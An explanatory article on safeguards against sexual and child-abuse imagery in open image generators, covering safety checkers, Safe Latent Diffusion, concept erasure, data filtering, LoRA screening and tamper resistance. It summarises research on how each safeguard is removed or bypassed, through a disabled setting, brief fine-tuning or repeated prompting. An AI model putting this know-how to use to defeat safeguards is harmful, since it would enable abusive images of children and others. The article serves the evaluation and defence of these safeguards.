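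No published study appears to separate the effect of removing the checker from the effects of the model's abilities and of later fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues could not directly link particular safeguards to harm because developers disclose so little about what they do. The three effects are also hard to separate in principle. Someone making an abusive picture of a classmate needs a model that can draw nudity, usually needs fine-tuning or image editing to get the likeness, and needs the checker to be absent or to miss the result. The last condition was by far the easiest to meet, so removing the checker probably explains little of the misuse, and a more accurate checker in the same place would probably have prevented little of it.

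## Do safeguards in the training data or the weights hold up better?

A developer can also build the safeguard into the model itself, either by leaving sexual images out of the training data or by changing the weights after training. Both are harder to remove than the safety checker, because undoing them takes further training rather than a changed setting. But in one experiment with image generators, 16 minutes of training restored most of what a filter had removed.

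| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can remove it | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | Separate program that runs on the finished image | Anyone who runs the model | One setting |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Code that runs while the image forms | Anyone who runs the model | Loading the ordinary pipeline |
| Concept erasure, safety fine-tuning | Weights, changed after training | Anyone who can fine-tune | Short fine-tuning, or an older copy of the weights |
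| Filtered training data | Weights that never learned the content | Anyone who can fine-tune | Suitable images and fine-tuning |
| Filters on a hosted service | The company's servers | The company | Users can only look for requests that get through |

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In October 2022, Rando and colleagues suggested curating the training data. Stability AI did so a month later for Stable Diffusion 2.0, removing sexual images but keeping images of children. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained why on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, even if its training data contained no images of abuse.

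Many users objected. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports accusations of censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes a group, Unstable Diffusion, that planned to raise money for unrestricted models. One of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things. Mostaque replied that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model with both kinds of content, and that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images. He said it was hard to remove content from a trained model and much easier to add it, and compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base on which users put their own toppings.

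This was a fair answer to the artists, but people with worse intentions can add the same content, which is the safeguard's main weakness. Still, people built few explicit models on Stable Diffusion 2, which suggests that the extra work mattered.

Some complaints had nothing to do with the filter. Users could no longer get pictures in the style of certain artists, which Mostaque attributed to the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to a version that LAION had trained on different data. This change probably also made the model less popular.

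### Steering the image while it forms

*Safe Latent Diffusion* leaves the training data and the weights alone and intervenes during generation. At each step, Stable Diffusion normally makes two estimates of the noise in the picture, u without the prompt and p with it, and exaggerates the difference between them so that the picture fits the prompt. The new method adds a third estimate, s, for a list of unwanted concepts such as nudity, violence and hate, and steers away from it:

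noise estimate = u + g × (p − u − m × (s − u))

Here g controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, and m controls the strength of the correction. The program calculates m separately for each number in the estimate and sets it to 0 where the prompt isn't leading towards the unwanted concepts, so a harmless picture should change little. The weakest setting leaves the first 15 of about 50 steps uncorrected so that the overall composition can form, while the strongest setting corrects from the start.

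The developers tested the method on 4,703 prompts from real users, only 1.5% of which contained toxic language. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as inappropriate without the method, 29% with its weakest setting and 9% with its strongest. In the sexual category, the share fell from 35% to 6%. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also around 9%, so many of the images they still flagged were probably harmless.

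However, the method protects against deliberate misuse no better than the checker does, because the correction is also optional code and the ordinary pipeline runs the same weights without it.

Steering also requires a model that has learned what it should avoid, so the developers advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. Yet when they measured how strongly the model associated certain countries with nudity, they got the best result by combining their method with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data had been filtered. The filter must have left enough knowledge for the steering to work, perhaps in the text encoder, which Stability AI had not trained on filtered data.

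### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights. It aims to remove a chosen concept while preserving the model's ability to draw everything else (*VisualErase*, 2026). *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes several approaches. One fine-tunes the model to move away from the concept when a prompt names it. Another replaces the concept with a more general one, so that a request for a particular painter's style might produce an ordinary painting. Faster methods skip the fine-tuning and calculate new values for the layers that connect words to the picture.

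A model with a concept erased from its weights has no separate part that a user could switch off. But many erasure methods mainly change how the model responds to certain words, and much of what it learned about the concept's appearance can remain. Fine-tuning then only has to reconnect the words to that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in language models, where training a finished model to suppress knowledge rarely changes it deeply enough to prevent recovery.

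*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning can restore an erased concept, using a harmless example, the style of Van Gogh. The researchers took six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with the style erased by a different method, and fine-tuned them for 100 steps on pictures in that style. With the CeFlune method, 99% of the test images were free of the style before fine-tuning and none were afterwards. Four other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn held up fairly well, falling from 92% to 72.5%, though 100 steps is a short attack and a determined attacker could continue. The researchers point out that easy restoration can be useful if a developer no longer needs the concept erased.

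Erasure also comes too late for a model that is already public, because someone who wants the removed content can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead.

### Filtering children out of the training data

Under Mostaque's rule, developers must remove either sexual content or images of children from the training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested removing images of children. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend this for datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. The researchers also chose it because "child" is easier to define than "sexual". They note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could produce explicit images despite its filter.

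Researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find images of children in a dataset, using the images, the captions or both. The best method found 94% of the images with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

The team could not use abuse images for legal and ethical reasons, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Their filter removed images of children but left glasses in the data, just as a real filter of this kind would leave adult sexual content. They trained models with Stable Diffusion's architecture from scratch, with and without the filter, on one dataset of 2.3 million images and another of 34 million. People recruited online judged whether the generated pictures showed a child with glasses.

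The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed 12 attempts after training on the smaller dataset and 9 after training on the larger, so roughly 23% and 30% of single attempts succeeded. The children in these pictures looked about 15 years old on average, compared with 7 or 8 in pictures from the unfiltered models. The filter had an effect, but someone could get past it in a few minutes without changing the model.

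Fine-tuning for 16 minutes on one graphics card removed most of the remaining protection. The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed no more. The children still looked about three years older. Filtering made no significant difference when the team taught the models the appearance of particular children, although this result is based on few pictures and five internal raters.

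A better detector would not solve the problem of fine-tuning. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, too late for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to have seen it. About a hundred attempts to generate it from descriptions failed. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

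Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in its training data had contained children and were filtered out. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a mother.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that concept filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. This is nearly right for users who are willing to fine-tune. The Pokémon test is more encouraging about users who only write prompts, since every attempt failed when the training data contained nothing to build on. A much more thorough filter could stop these users even on an open model.

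The stand-in also limits what the study can establish. Most of the pictures showed faces, and everyone in them was clothed, so real abuse images could be easier or harder to produce. The datasets were far smaller than those behind commercial models, though the researchers expect larger ones to make misuse easier. They tested filtering without other safeguards, and did not test Stability AI's choice to remove sexual content but keep images of children.

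### Why filtering worked better for language models

O'Brien and colleagues got a much better result with text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

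O'Brien and colleagues tested only text models, and there are several reasons to doubt that filtering would work as well for image generators. They suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. When they tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic text, those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. The ability to draw nudity is probably more like such a tendency than like a set of laboratory facts, because bodies, skin and poses appear in many harmless pictures, and a model needs to learn them to draw people at all.

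An image model also has much less to relearn. The biology tests contained about a thousand questions on separate facts, while Creţu and colleagues needed only 200 pictures to add a new character. Good training material is also harder to find for biology. Producing the biology dataset and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, whereas explicit pictures are easy to find online.

The two studies also used different filters. Creţu and colleagues' filter missed at least 6% of the images with children, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. This probably explains some of the gap, but not the Pokémon result, where none of the targeted content was left in the data.

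The filtered language models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt. Combining such prompts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Image editors may have a similar weakness, since users can upload a picture of something the model never learned to draw.

### What current models ship with

Developers now usually combine these methods. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says it filtered sexual images out of its training data with classifiers and fine-tuned its models for safety before release. It also checked part of the data against lists of known abuse images and found no matches. On its own service, the company runs filters on prompts and images, and human moderators review what the filters flag. During the year it sent 13 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

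Stability AI tested all its models for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material, using prompts for adult nudity as a substitute, and reported no problems. It gives no error rates for its filters and does not mention testing whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. The 13 reports come from the hosted service and do not cover copies on private computers.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes filtered training data, several rounds of safety fine-tuning, and filters that come with the open weights of its FLUX.2 family. The company hired the testing firm Cinder to try about 3,800 prompts on its five open models and on competitors' models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as the competitors' models, and safety fine-tuning reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

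The differences are large, but Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and compared the models with the worst performer instead of publishing plain failure rates. The test also could not measure resistance to fine-tuning. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder, which is plausible but untested.

The licence for FLUX.2 [dev], the largest open model in the family, is stricter than Stable Diffusion's was in 2022. It requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and Black Forest Labs may check known deployers at random, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*. Black Forest Labs makes people log in and accept the licence before they can download the weights from its official page, *FLUX.2-dev*. Unsloth offers the same weights without that step, though the licence still applies. The two smallest FLUX.2 models use Apache 2.0, a standard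 software licence that doesn't restrict what people make.

In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released a newer open model, described in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). It runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and one version is meant for fine-tuning. Safety tests before release cover only part of what people will do with such a model.

Websites that host fine-tuned models can add another safeguard by screening the files people upload. People often share their changes to a model as LoRAs, small files of extra weights that others load on top of the original. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen these files by feeding random noise into the modified model and examining its internal activity. The method never produces a picture, which matters because even attempting to generate child sexual abuse material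 is illegal in some countries. The paper reports that the method reliably recognised LoRAs trained on such material. The method can't catch files that people share privately, and it isn't designed to detect harmful combinations of individually harmless LoRAs.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives attempts to remove it by changing the weights. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, include this among four requirements for a related problem, stopping open models from editing or imitating people's pictures without permission:

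- **Protection effectiveness:** the model should hinder unauthorised use of protected pictures.
- **Clean fidelity:** it should work as before on all other pictures.
- **Compatibility:** it should support the tools that people already use to protect their pictures.
- **Tamper resistance:** the protection should survive changes to the released weights.

Apart from compatibility, the same requirements make sense for safeguards against sexual content.

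The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to spoil edits of protected pictures, then trained it further against simulated attempts to remove this behaviour. Without the extra training, an attacker removed the protection in one pass through a small set of paintings. With the extra training, the protection lasted for all 20 passes, although it was noticeably weaker in a second run. Nobody had adapted the attack to this defence, so a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

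The extra training also made the model worse at reproducing ordinary pictures, which affects everyone who uses it. A standard measure of accuracy fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, which means the squared error roughly tripled. Kang and colleagues describe the improvement as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The International AI Safety Report similarly says that methods for making open-weight models resistant to tampering are still immature.
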